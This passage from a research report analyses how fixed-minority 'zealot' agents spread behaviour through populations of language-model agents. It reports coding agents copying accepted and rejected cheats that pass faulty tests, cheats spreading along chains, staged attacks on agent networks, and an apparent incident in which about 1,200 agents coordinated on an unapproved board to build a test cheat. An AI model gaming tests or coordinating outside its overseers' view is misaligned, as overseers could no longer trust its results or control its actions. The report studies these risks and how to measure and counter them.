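Other experiments suggest that a divided group is much less persuasive than a unanimous one. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), each model answered after six other agents. In one version, Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. A minority of zealots can't create that kind of unanimity until it has already won over most of the population. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in an initially correct majority almost always ended up correct, whereas weaker models that faced a wrong majority tended to defer to it.

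Zealots might also be more effective if they ask for small changes. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to answers close to its own but hardly at all to distant ones. The study suggests leading a model to a distant answer through a series of plausible steps, much like the indirect routes between conventions. It also found that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five, which fits a curve that depends on the balance of opinion rather than the number of agents.

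### Zealots that argue

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested zealots that argue for their view. The researchers gave 200 language-model agents the profiles of Reddit users and let them discuss a topic for 50 steps. Another 80 agents, the zealots, made up 29% of the total and argued throughout against the initial majority's view. Opposition to capitalism rose from 2% to 35%, but opposition to feminism rose only from 0% to 0.5%. The zealots' side did not win a majority in either case.

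How much of the change remained depended on how long the zealots stayed. In the discussion of abortion, removing them at step 10 let opinion return almost to where it would have been without them. Removing them at step 20 left part of the shift, and removing them at step 30 left a gain of 5.5 percentage points at the end. He, Shen and colleagues describe this last result as equivalent to keeping the zealots until step 50. However, zealots who stayed in their main experiment gained 12.5 points, so removal at step 30 may have lost some of the effect.

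The zealots' visibility mattered as well as their number. In a separate test with 50 ordinary agents, a single zealot whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. De Marzo and colleagues likewise note that their agents respond to the opinions they see, not to the true composition of the population. Someone who controls what the agents see could therefore fake a majority without running any zealots.

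Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found lock-in for claims about the next day's temperature or commute. When they gradually added zealots to populations of 30 agents and then removed them all, nearly all agents kept the zealots' belief. Trust in the source strongly affected how easily a belief spread. An agent needed endorsements from about 3 of 10 peers to accept a plausible claim if the peers were experts, and from more than 9 if they were unreliable.

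However, their prompt favoured the zealots. They told each agent to tend to accept what enough trusted peers accepted, and they described the other peers as not having weighed in, so nobody argued against the claim. Agents described in the prompt as highly sceptical never adopted it.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) reports that zealots mostly failed to win agents over. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer, then used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Making 10% of the agents zealots shifted average confidence by at most 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. But agreement often broke down, and with one Qwen model the share of runs reaching consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

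This result is consistent with De Marzo and colleagues' findings, because 10% is below most of the thresholds in the table above and each agent heard only one neighbour per round. Part of the loss of consensus may also come from the study's definition of consensus, which required the standard deviation of confidence to be below 0.12. If that calculation included the zealots, whose confidence stayed at 0.95, a run would fail even if the other 90% of agents agreed perfectly on a value below 0.55.

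### What the simple prompt leaves out

The prompt used by De Marzo and colleagues contains no arguments, consequences or explanation of the two opinions, so an agent has little besides the majority on which to base its choice. Changing the prompt's introduction in four ways preserved the shape of the curve but altered β and h, in some cases enough to change whether a flip would last. The measured thresholds therefore depend on both the model and the prompt.

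The agents' lack of memory probably matters even more. An agent that doesn't know its own previous opinion can't be reluctant to abandon it. Such reluctance would slow the zealots, but it could also help converts keep the new opinion after the zealots leave. Memory could instead lead agents back to their old opinion. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had given in to a unanimous wrong majority. In three of the four models, these agents still represented the fact behind their original answer. If they can act on it once the pressure ends, some apparent conversions may be temporary.

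Larger populations could also behave differently if a model responds less reliably to a long list of opinions. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that conformity strength usually fell as groups grew. The later study by De Marzo and colleagues found that it stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) notes that consensus requires β above 1 at any group size, so a maximum size exists only if β falls below 1 as the list gets longer. Beyond that size, zealots could still influence other agents while present, but no majority would sustain itself after the zealots left.

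The agents that De Marzo and colleagues tested also had no information about which opinion had worked well for others. A coding agent that sees that a reviewer accepted another agent's work has a reason to copy that work regardless of how many others agree.

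## Tests of whether language-model agents copy successful peers

Many studies assume that AI agents copy successful peers, though they can seem to show it. Language models write strategies or play a game, and then a formula determines who copies whom. These studies show what would happen if agents copied success. In a smaller set of experiments, the agents see how their peers did and decide whether to copy them.

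### When a formula does the copying

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users with AI assistants. Each user had one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective-minded. The models had written their strategies as code beforehand. In each generation, the assistants played a game in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and switched to that user's model and instruction with a probability given by the Fermi rule.

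The three games were a public-goods game, a collective-risk game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and a game with a shared resource that overuse destroys. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare | Most common setup in groups of 64 |
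|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish (80%) |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% | Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish (38%) |

Selfish instructions won every game in large groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some happen to contain only cooperators. Contributors also lose less in small groups, since they get back half of each contribution to the public good in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64.

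They say their simulation shows where the dynamics lead, but not how long a real deployment would take to get there. A complete takeover can't last in the simulation, because two or three users per generation change their model or instruction at random.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, applied the same rule to five models and found that the winner depended on population size. In their game, groups of six players start with 40 units each and pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone may lose what they have kept. Whoever pays least in a group earns most in it, so when the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped the last payment. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a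 population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid exactly its share, won at moderate and high risk.

Both studies set the selection strength to 1, but its effect differs because they scale payoffs differently. Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap gives a 73% chance of switching. Huynh and colleagues kept payoffs in units, so a gap of 5 units out of 40 already gives a 99.3% chance.

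Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight Llama 3 70B agents split restaurant bills. Some agents, the defectors, were assigned to order the expensive meal until somebody punished them. The rest ordered the cheap meal. Some of these punished nobody, ordinary punishers punished only defectors, and "moralists" also punished agents who failed to punish. When the model chose the size of the penalty, the defectors won. When a penalty took three or six times as much from its target as from the punisher, the defectors disappeared, and either moralists took over or they shared the population with ordinary punishers. Those two strategies earn the same once no defectors are left, so which one spreads depends on chance. Each of the six conditions ran only once, for ten rounds of meals.

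Cooperation did better in repeated games between two players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had two models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They put 12 players through a Moran process until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models received a plain prompt:

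| Author of the strategies | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with 10% of moves flipped | Critical share of aggressive zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% | 26% |
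| Copying at random | 33% | 67% | 67% | none |

The last column is this report's own calculation from the two studies' average payoffs without flipped moves. It uses Nakajima and Masuda's formula for a large population at w = 1 and assumes that zealots always use the aggressive strategies and ordinary agents start out cooperative. It excludes the neutral strategies.

Aggressive strategies mostly lost because the cooperative ones retaliated. Flipped moves reduce the difference between the two, since players then also retaliate against accidents. Across all the newer models and prompts, about 65% of the runs with flipped moves and an aggressive majority ended with only aggressive agents, which is close to what random copying would produce. Cooperative zealots would take over much more easily than aggressive ones. By the same formula, with ChatGPT-4o's strategies, they could overturn an aggressive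 population while making up less than 1% of the agents.

None of these simulations of copying included a zealot. Their results are evidence about which model-written strategies earn more, and don't depend on whether language models actually copy.

### Do agents follow payoffs when left alone?

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that language-model agents copy successful peers. It multiplied all the payoffs of a game by the same factor. This leaves the game unchanged but makes the Fermi rule more sensitive, because only the product of payoff and selection strength matters. In all 80 versions of the imitation model, permanent defection was more common at the highest stakes than at the lowest. The language models showed the opposite trend. They weren't copying anyone, so the result is little evidence of how they would copy,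 but it shows that an imitation formula can get even the direction of their behaviour wrong.

Huynh and colleagues also seated single models with five scripted partners who never changed, which makes the partners zealots, though far too many of them to be a committed minority. Partners who paid nothing always did better than the model if it paid anything. An agent that copied success would therefore have stopped paying. None of the models stopped completely:

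| Model | Usual payment (of 40 units) | Beside partners who pay nothing | Beside partners who pay the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35 | 31 | 33 |

The first three models paid less than usual beside misers, but they also paid less beside the most generous partners, which is the opposite of copying them. They apparently did so because their money was no longer needed or no longer useful, so "without adaptation" in the study's title is a little too strong. The size of the risk had little effect, explaining at most 5% of the variation in four models' payments, while the type of partner explained 69% to 92%. The models still adjusted poorly. They played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and only when the optimum was the fair share that most of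 the models pay by default.

Other group games also suggest that agents follow the majority, which the experiments with visible opinions measured more directly. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen agents defected completely among themselves, but four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating 99.5% of the time for 20 rounds. If the defector earns most, as it normally does in contribution games, Qwen moved away from the more profitable behaviour. In groups with both Qwen and Grok and no manager, the two drifted towards contributing nothing.

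*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) planted agents that persistently favoured defection in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. However, these rates include the planted agents' own moves. If the planted agents always defected and made up 13% of the population in the first case and 16% in the second, the whole drop would occur even if no other agent changed its behaviour.

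### Copying a better option

Search tasks come closer to a clean test because agents can see a peer's choice and its payoff. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, ten agents chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could use some of its token budget to see a peer's latest choice and payoff. In 93.2% of comparable cases where GPT-OSS-20B agents used a copied option, that option was better than any they had found on their own.

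That result might not show that agents chose to copy successful peers, because most peers may already have been using good options, in which case copying anyone would have helped. Agents that could see their peers collectively tried far fewer options and earned about 21% less in total than agents that worked alone. A simple hand-written algorithm did gain from watching peers in the same environment, so useful information was available.

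In a second experiment, the agents wrote, copied and revised skill files. By the end, most agents' skills descended from one or two of the population's first revisions. This resembles a takeover, but the skills that spread needn't have been better than the others. In the voter model, where agents copy each other at random, everyone's strategy also eventually traces back to a single ancestor.

The agents studied by He and colleagues followed their neighbours' positions on a grid much more than their neighbours' scores, which is evidence against success-based copying. The agents also had little worth copying from one another, because by default they tended to start in the middle of the grid. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random improved the group's payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

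### One accepted cheat is enough

The largest direct test is Vaid's series of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. These used the coding problems whose faulty test only a forbidden trick could pass. In one experiment, the shared record showed between zero and three teammates whose cheats the system had accepted:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
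| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first example produced most of the effect in all three models, whereas an agent that follows majorities would respond weakly to one example and strongly to several.

Some of this cheating was not imitation. Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view came largely from a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with nobody to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that sentence and 4 of 68 when they didn't. Agents also responded to failure, and 14% cheated when they had six honest teammates whose code had failed, compared with none when the record was empty. Some agents evidently worked out for themselves what would pass, helped by seeing a teammate succeed or fail.

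Agents copied an accepted cheat more often when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84 agents) than when it presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). They copied the strategy rather than the text, since every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code.

### What copying a rejected cheat implies

Agents often copied cheats that had been rejected, so a peer's success can't be the only reason they copy. When an audit reversed a cheat's acceptance and the record also reported a penalty for the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record (34%) cheated.

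The selection strength w can be inferred from these rates, though Vaid did not measure it. Suppose an accepted cheat has a payoff of 1 and a rejected one a payoff of 0. In the Moran process, the rejected cheat is then 1 − w times as likely to be copied as the accepted one. A drop from 96% to 68% corresponds to a w of about 0.3, and a drop from 96% to 34% to a w of about 0.65. By this estimate, success only partly determines what the agents copy. In the theory, weaker selection means that fewer zealots are needed to spread a strategy that scores badly.

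An accepted cheat scores better than honest work and needs no critical mass to spread, so a population with w between 0.3 and 0.65 is vulnerable to zealots for both accepted and rejected cheats.

I'd put limited weight on those values of w.

The agents could run the visible tests themselves, and a cheat passes those tests even when it is labelled as rejected in the record. An agent that copies a rejected cheat may therefore trust the tests more than the label, rather than being indifferent to success. Some of the 34% may also not have been copying, because between 6% and 44% of agents cheated with no cheat in view, depending on whether the instructions explained acceptance.

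### Models that don't copy, and models that swap places

Claude Opus 5.5 declined to copy an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them, so it evidently understood the situation. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied the cheat, as did two small open models.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the reverse order. They trained small open models until they cheated on coding problems, then showed the cheating models' passing submissions to other models as examples. The table covers a cheat that looks like ordinary supporting code. Its last column gives the share of runs in which the model cheated at least once while revising, among runs where its first attempt failed.

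| Model | Cheated after 3 examples | After 10 examples | While revising a failed attempt (10 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The two studies don't contradict each other, because no model appears as a copier in both. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7 in the same test, which suggests that a model's version matters at least as much as the company that made it. The tasks also differed. Many of the problems used by Hu and colleagues had an honest solution that could pass, but none of Vaid's did.

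GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed, it copied while revising in a quarter of runs. A test limited to first attempts would therefore have classed it as immune. Revising gives a model several chances to cheat, which explains part of the rise. Still, the pattern resembles pairwise comparison, where an agent that is doing badly is more likely to switch strategies.

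A low rate can also mean that a model isn't able to copy. Most of the smaller open models hardly copied the cheat from code, which Hu and colleagues say may reflect difficulty in recognising or implementing it. Several did cheat when a plan described the cheat in words. With a cheating planner, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 16% of problems in a single attempt, though it had never copied the same cheat from code on first attempts.

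The best evidence that success affects what models copy comes from a test in which a model combined four candidate solutions into a final one. When only the cheat had passed, the final solution often contained it, especially with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an honest candidate had also passed, the final solution almost never contained the cheat, even with models that otherwise copied it readily.

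### When the source leaves

Hu and colleagues also removed the original cheater by building chains in which each agent saw only passing submissions from the agent before it. After the first step, none of the agents had been trained to cheat. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and it grew with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The code in those chains also gained comments justifying the cheat, which became more persuasive along the chain.

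Whether a rare cheat grows depends on a propagation factor:

$$R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ is the chance that it solves the problem when none are. If a small fraction x of the passing submissions are cheats, an agent sees one with probability about kx and then cheats with probability θ₁. Agents produce honest passing work at a rate of about u₀. The fraction of cheats in the next step is therefore about kθ₁x/u₀ = Rx, so the fraction grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

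Suppose an agent sees five examples and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. If it solves 80% of the problems honestly, R is 0.63 and the cheat dies out. If it solves 30%, R is 1.67 and the cheat spreads. It spreads in the second case because there are fewer honest successes, even though the agent is just as willing to cheat in both. The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, but Vaid's results show that they sometimes do.

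A zealot changes the first case, because the cheat can no longer die out. If zealots write a share p of all passing submissions, the cheats settle at about

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)R}$$

With p at 1% and R at 0.63, that is about 2.6%. Removing the zealots would then end the cheating. Above 1, zealots are needed only to start it, and it can outlast them. (This extension isn't in the study and holds only while cheats are rare.)

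Vaid tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem would cheat on a second, where the record was empty. Of those that had seen one, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to have persisted within a conversation but mostly disappeared when a new agent took over.

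### One cheater and 64 honest agents

Vaid's network experiment is the closest thing to a zealot experiment with coding agents. Each network had 256 agents, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted zealot (0.4% of the agents) cheated in every round, while 64 opposing zealots always submitted honest code. These 64 agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings about the faulty test in others.

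On one problem, with silent honest agents, cheating among the 191 ordinary agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The voter model predicts that, with one zealot for cheating and 64 for honest work, average support for cheating should settle at 1 in 65, or 1.5%. Agents were evidently much more willing to switch from honest work to cheating than to switch back.

It is less clear how much the planted cheater contributed. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11% of the ordinary agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Most of these agents must have started cheating for another reason, perhaps because they saw honest code fail. Every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no comparison to show how far cheating would have spread without one.

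On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. They apparently came from different agents, who had never seen the first problem, because each agent worked on only one problem and four networks of 191 ordinary agents produce 3,056 submissions in four rounds. The result is therefore probably not evidence about whether the cheating on the first problem had locked in. It bears on whether a zealot can start a spread at all, and the answer differed completely between the two problems. On the second, a permanent cheater was present for the whole run and converted nobody.

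Vaid also reports that agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. If that comparison covers all the networks, it includes thousands of submissions to the second problem from agents who had no cheating neighbour and didn't cheat. Those submissions would make the neighbours' effect look larger than it is.

When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Silent example didn't help, and the honest agents' code may even have done harm because it visibly failed. The warnings helped by telling the others why it failed and what the rule was. In the copying models, by contrast, an opposing zealot helps only by giving others someone to copy.

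In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat did not change the rate. Warnings in the team chat reduced cheating, but a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

Timing mattered even more. After a chat warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Checking work before accepting it avoids that problem. When Hu and colleagues had separate models review code before release, every reviewer reduced the number of cheats that got through, but the strictest ones also rejected genuine solutions.

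## Observations of deployed agent populations

No published case so far clearly shows a fixed minority taking over a deployed population, although several episodes look like one at first. In the experiments, researchers knew which agents were fixed and usually knew what the others had read, but observers of deployed populations rarely know either.

### Who gets attention on Moltbook

Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

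In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts from the first twelve days and found that 1% of accounts had received 97% of the upvotes. The earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the latest quarter averaged 1.9, though the later accounts also had less time to collect them.

Some of those votes may not have been real. One post in that collection had 886,840 upvotes, but Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose 40 days of data cover the same period, found no post with more than 7,858. Perhaps the platform corrected its counts in between. Attention was still very unequal when Price and colleagues left out the top 1% of accounts.

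Who reads whom matters more for zealots. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mapped comments and replies among 22,021 agents. The median agent had 5 connections and the most connected had 16,879. Only 13% of connections ran both ways. Price and colleagues found 1%, but they could not see replies to comments.

In Price and colleagues' data, the most prolific commenter wrote under posts by 3,473 authors, a quarter of that network. A zealot in that position could have the same advantage as the hubs in the naming-game simulations if the authors read the comments on their posts. Many authors probably didn't read them. In 91.4% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, the author never commented again, and the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies until about 1 March.

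### Do the agents change one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents respond to votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks (of ten posts, for example) and selected the best- and worst-scoring 30% of each block. They then measured whether the next block was closer in meaning to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. On average it was neither, and the results looked the same when they randomly shuffled the scores.

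A second test compared what an agent wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. The agent's later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

These results are evidence against strong mutual influence on what agents write about, but they could easily miss a specific habit, such as posting a link or using a trick, that spreads between agents that keep their usual topics. The first test also measures how agents respond to their own scores, whereas copying success means responding to other agents' scores. Both tests depend on agents that post often, but two-thirds of the posting accounts in Price and colleagues' data posted only once.

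Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a different conclusion about votes. They found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, and interpret this as a response to reward. However, the same pattern would appear if agents' most upvoted posts tended to be early ones. They probably did, because attention became scarcer as the platform filled up. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the proportion of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around 5 February.

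*The Moltbook Files* (2026) also cites earlier studies that reported a shift towards upvoted patterns. The evidence on votes is therefore mixed, and none of it shows agents adopting the habits of a fixed-policy minority.

### A habit that filled the feed

The closest thing to a visible takeover was a wave of posts containing commands for a token called MBC-20. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 such posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posting of all kinds peaked at 148,897 posts a day, on 11 and 12 February, so the wave's size and date differ between the two datasets.

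The share of posts that are token commands can overstate the share of agents using them. If a fifth of the active agents each posted 100 token commands a day and the rest each posted once about something else, the commands would make up 96% of posts even though 80% of the agents had never used one. The daily count also doesn't show how many agents began posting commands after seeing others do it, and owners had a financial reason to start without any example. Other agents noticed the surge in commands, and 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it in unrelated communities were complaints.

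On 14 February, Moltbook changed its instructions to ban cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. The number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posting dropped too. Even that decline didn't last, and by the end of the month the share was above 50%.

The habits that made Moltbook famous were much rarer. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans, in 0.51% of posts before an outage at the start of February and 0.18% afterwards. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Using a much broader list of religious words, Price and colleagues also found a decline, from 14.3% of posts on 29 January to 3.5% ten days later.

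A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that agents changed their behaviour, because the population was also changing. Of the agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues saw act at least five times, 92.7% were last active more than two days before the 40-day period ended. A habit can disappear because its users leave, or spread because newcomers already have it. The zealot models assume a fixed population, so they leave out both possibilities.

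### How much people steered

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li uses the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will make the intervals less regular. Li measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced.

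I doubt that the second figure measures human influence well. On 5 February, during the study period, Moltbook changed the checking interval from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for two days under the old interval and five days under the new one would score about 1.1 without any human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts they examined, but they took the very short gaps between actions as a sign of automated scripts.

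There is better evidence that a few operators could produce a huge amount of text. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial collection, nearly all of them on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a single script. Their share then dropped to 0.5%. (Li's full collection held only 11.6% of all comments on the platform, so their true share could have been as low as 3.4%.)

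These accounts were persistent, like zealots, but their comments varied more than other agents' comments, so they may not have promoted any one habit that others could copy.

The number of people behind the agents is also uncertain. Li cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent. The first count includes agents that never posted. The second would count a person with several X accounts more than once, and 71% of the accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. One owner with many agents could easily introduce a large group of zealots.

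### One file, many agents

Agents can also change together without copying one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files with activity on the site. After a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Every example in the instructions used the "general" community, and 63.4% of all posts went there.

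Li traced the phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage, to the platform's own suggestions, though its frequency could be mistaken for a sign of agents copying each other. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the discussion to what each agent has in its context, such as identity files and instructions.

The before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and Moltbook sometimes changed several rules at once. Still, the comparisons show that someone who controls a file every agent obeys can make the agents' behaviour uniform much faster than imitation would, without needing any zealots.

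Public skill registries could produce the same effect. Moltbook is a skill, and once an owner installs it, the agent keeps downloading whatever checklist the platform currently publishes. Installing the skill once therefore exposes the agent to every later change, and the author of a popular skill could switch all its users to a new strategy at once.

There is little data on how agents or owners choose skills. The registry ClawHub accounted for 48.4% of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues found on Moltbook, but four-fifths of all links were in comments, in a pattern that looked like automated spam. Links also show only that something was promoted, not that anyone installed it. Zhu and colleagues found many near-copies among published skills, which shows that skill authors reuse one another's work but not which versions agents use. Testing whether agents or owners copy popular choices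 would require a registry to record which skills they saw, how the registry ranked those skills and which one they installed.

### Agent networks inside companies

Companies can see much more of what their own agents do. In *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), Microsoft Research describes attacks its researchers staged on a live internal platform. According to *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the platform had more than 100 always-on agents, each representing a person, which interacted through forums, private messages and a marketplace.

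In the tests, an attacker could take over the way agents checked one another's claims, so that the checking reinforced falsehoods. Information also passed through chains of unaware agents, which made its source hard to trace from any one agent's position. Zealots would be hard to find for the same reason, because an agent's records might show only the agent that passed it the claim.

Microsoft Research also reports that a small fraction of agents adopted protective habits that limited how far attacks spread. If these agents kept their habits whatever the others did, they would be zealots for caution. They may have learned the habits from one another or developed them separately. Adding a few cautious agents would be likely to make others cautious only if the habits were learned from other agents.

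The clearest case of behaviour spreading between agents outside an experiment comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running inside the company coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used the board over a week. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across an entire test, and they spent days developing it further together. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings.

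The board let agents learn from one another, which their separate environments should have prevented. The agents built on one another's work instead of copying a fixed minority, so this wasn't a takeover by zealots as the models describe it. Because agents could expect a better score from the cheat, it could spread without a critical mass of zealots.

### Why watching is not enough

Even a complete record of agents' posts would not establish why they share a habit. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that three explanations for similar behaviour among connected people generally cannot be separated without strong assumptions. People may influence one another, they may have formed ties because they were already alike, or their own traits may cause the behaviour directly. *Challenges to estimating contagion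 effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people may also behave alike because they share an environment.

All of these apply to AI agents. Suppose half of a population runs on a model that uses some phrase 60% of the time, and the other half on a model that uses it 2% of the time. No agent copies another, but 80% of the posts each agent reads come from agents on its own model. An agent that has just read a post with the phrase will use it 47% of the time, compared with 24% for an agent that has just read one without it. An observer who didn't know the models could easily mistake this for imitation.

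An agent that acts after another isn't necessarily imitating it. If news breaks at a random moment, agents that check every 30 minutes see it after 15 minutes on average, and agents that check every four hours see it after two hours. The slower agents appear to follow the faster ones even though both are responding to the same news. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that early activity on Moltbook looked more like such parallel reactions, mixed with posts that drew little response, than like sustained conversation.

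Fixed agents are also hard to recognise from outside. An ordinary agent that switches strategy in 5% of its updates has a 36% chance of showing no change over 20 updates. It takes 59 updates to bring that chance below 5%, but 46% of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data acted only once. On a plateau, most ordinary agents keep the old strategy for long periods, so they look like zealots. A real zealot can vary its wording while always promoting the same thing.

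### What to measure

Logs of which posts each agent read would help most, especially if they include the posts that an agent saw and ignored. With such logs, a platform could hide a new post from a random half of the agents and compare the two halves. Shared models and shared news would affect both halves equally, so a lasting difference would be evidence of influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention a similar experiment on a human platform, where a randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

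The next quantity is the share of agents that never change their policy. Operators can often estimate it from their agents' instructions, which outsiders can't see. As in the network simulations, each agent should count in proportion to how much of its output the other agents see. These weights would come from the logs.

The models also need the rate of updating, meaning how often an agent reconsiders its strategy. Without it, nobody can convert rounds into clock time. In the voter model, a zealot share of 9.1% takes over 10,000 ordinary agents in about 80 rounds:

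| Time between an agent's updates | Time for 80 rounds |
|---|---|
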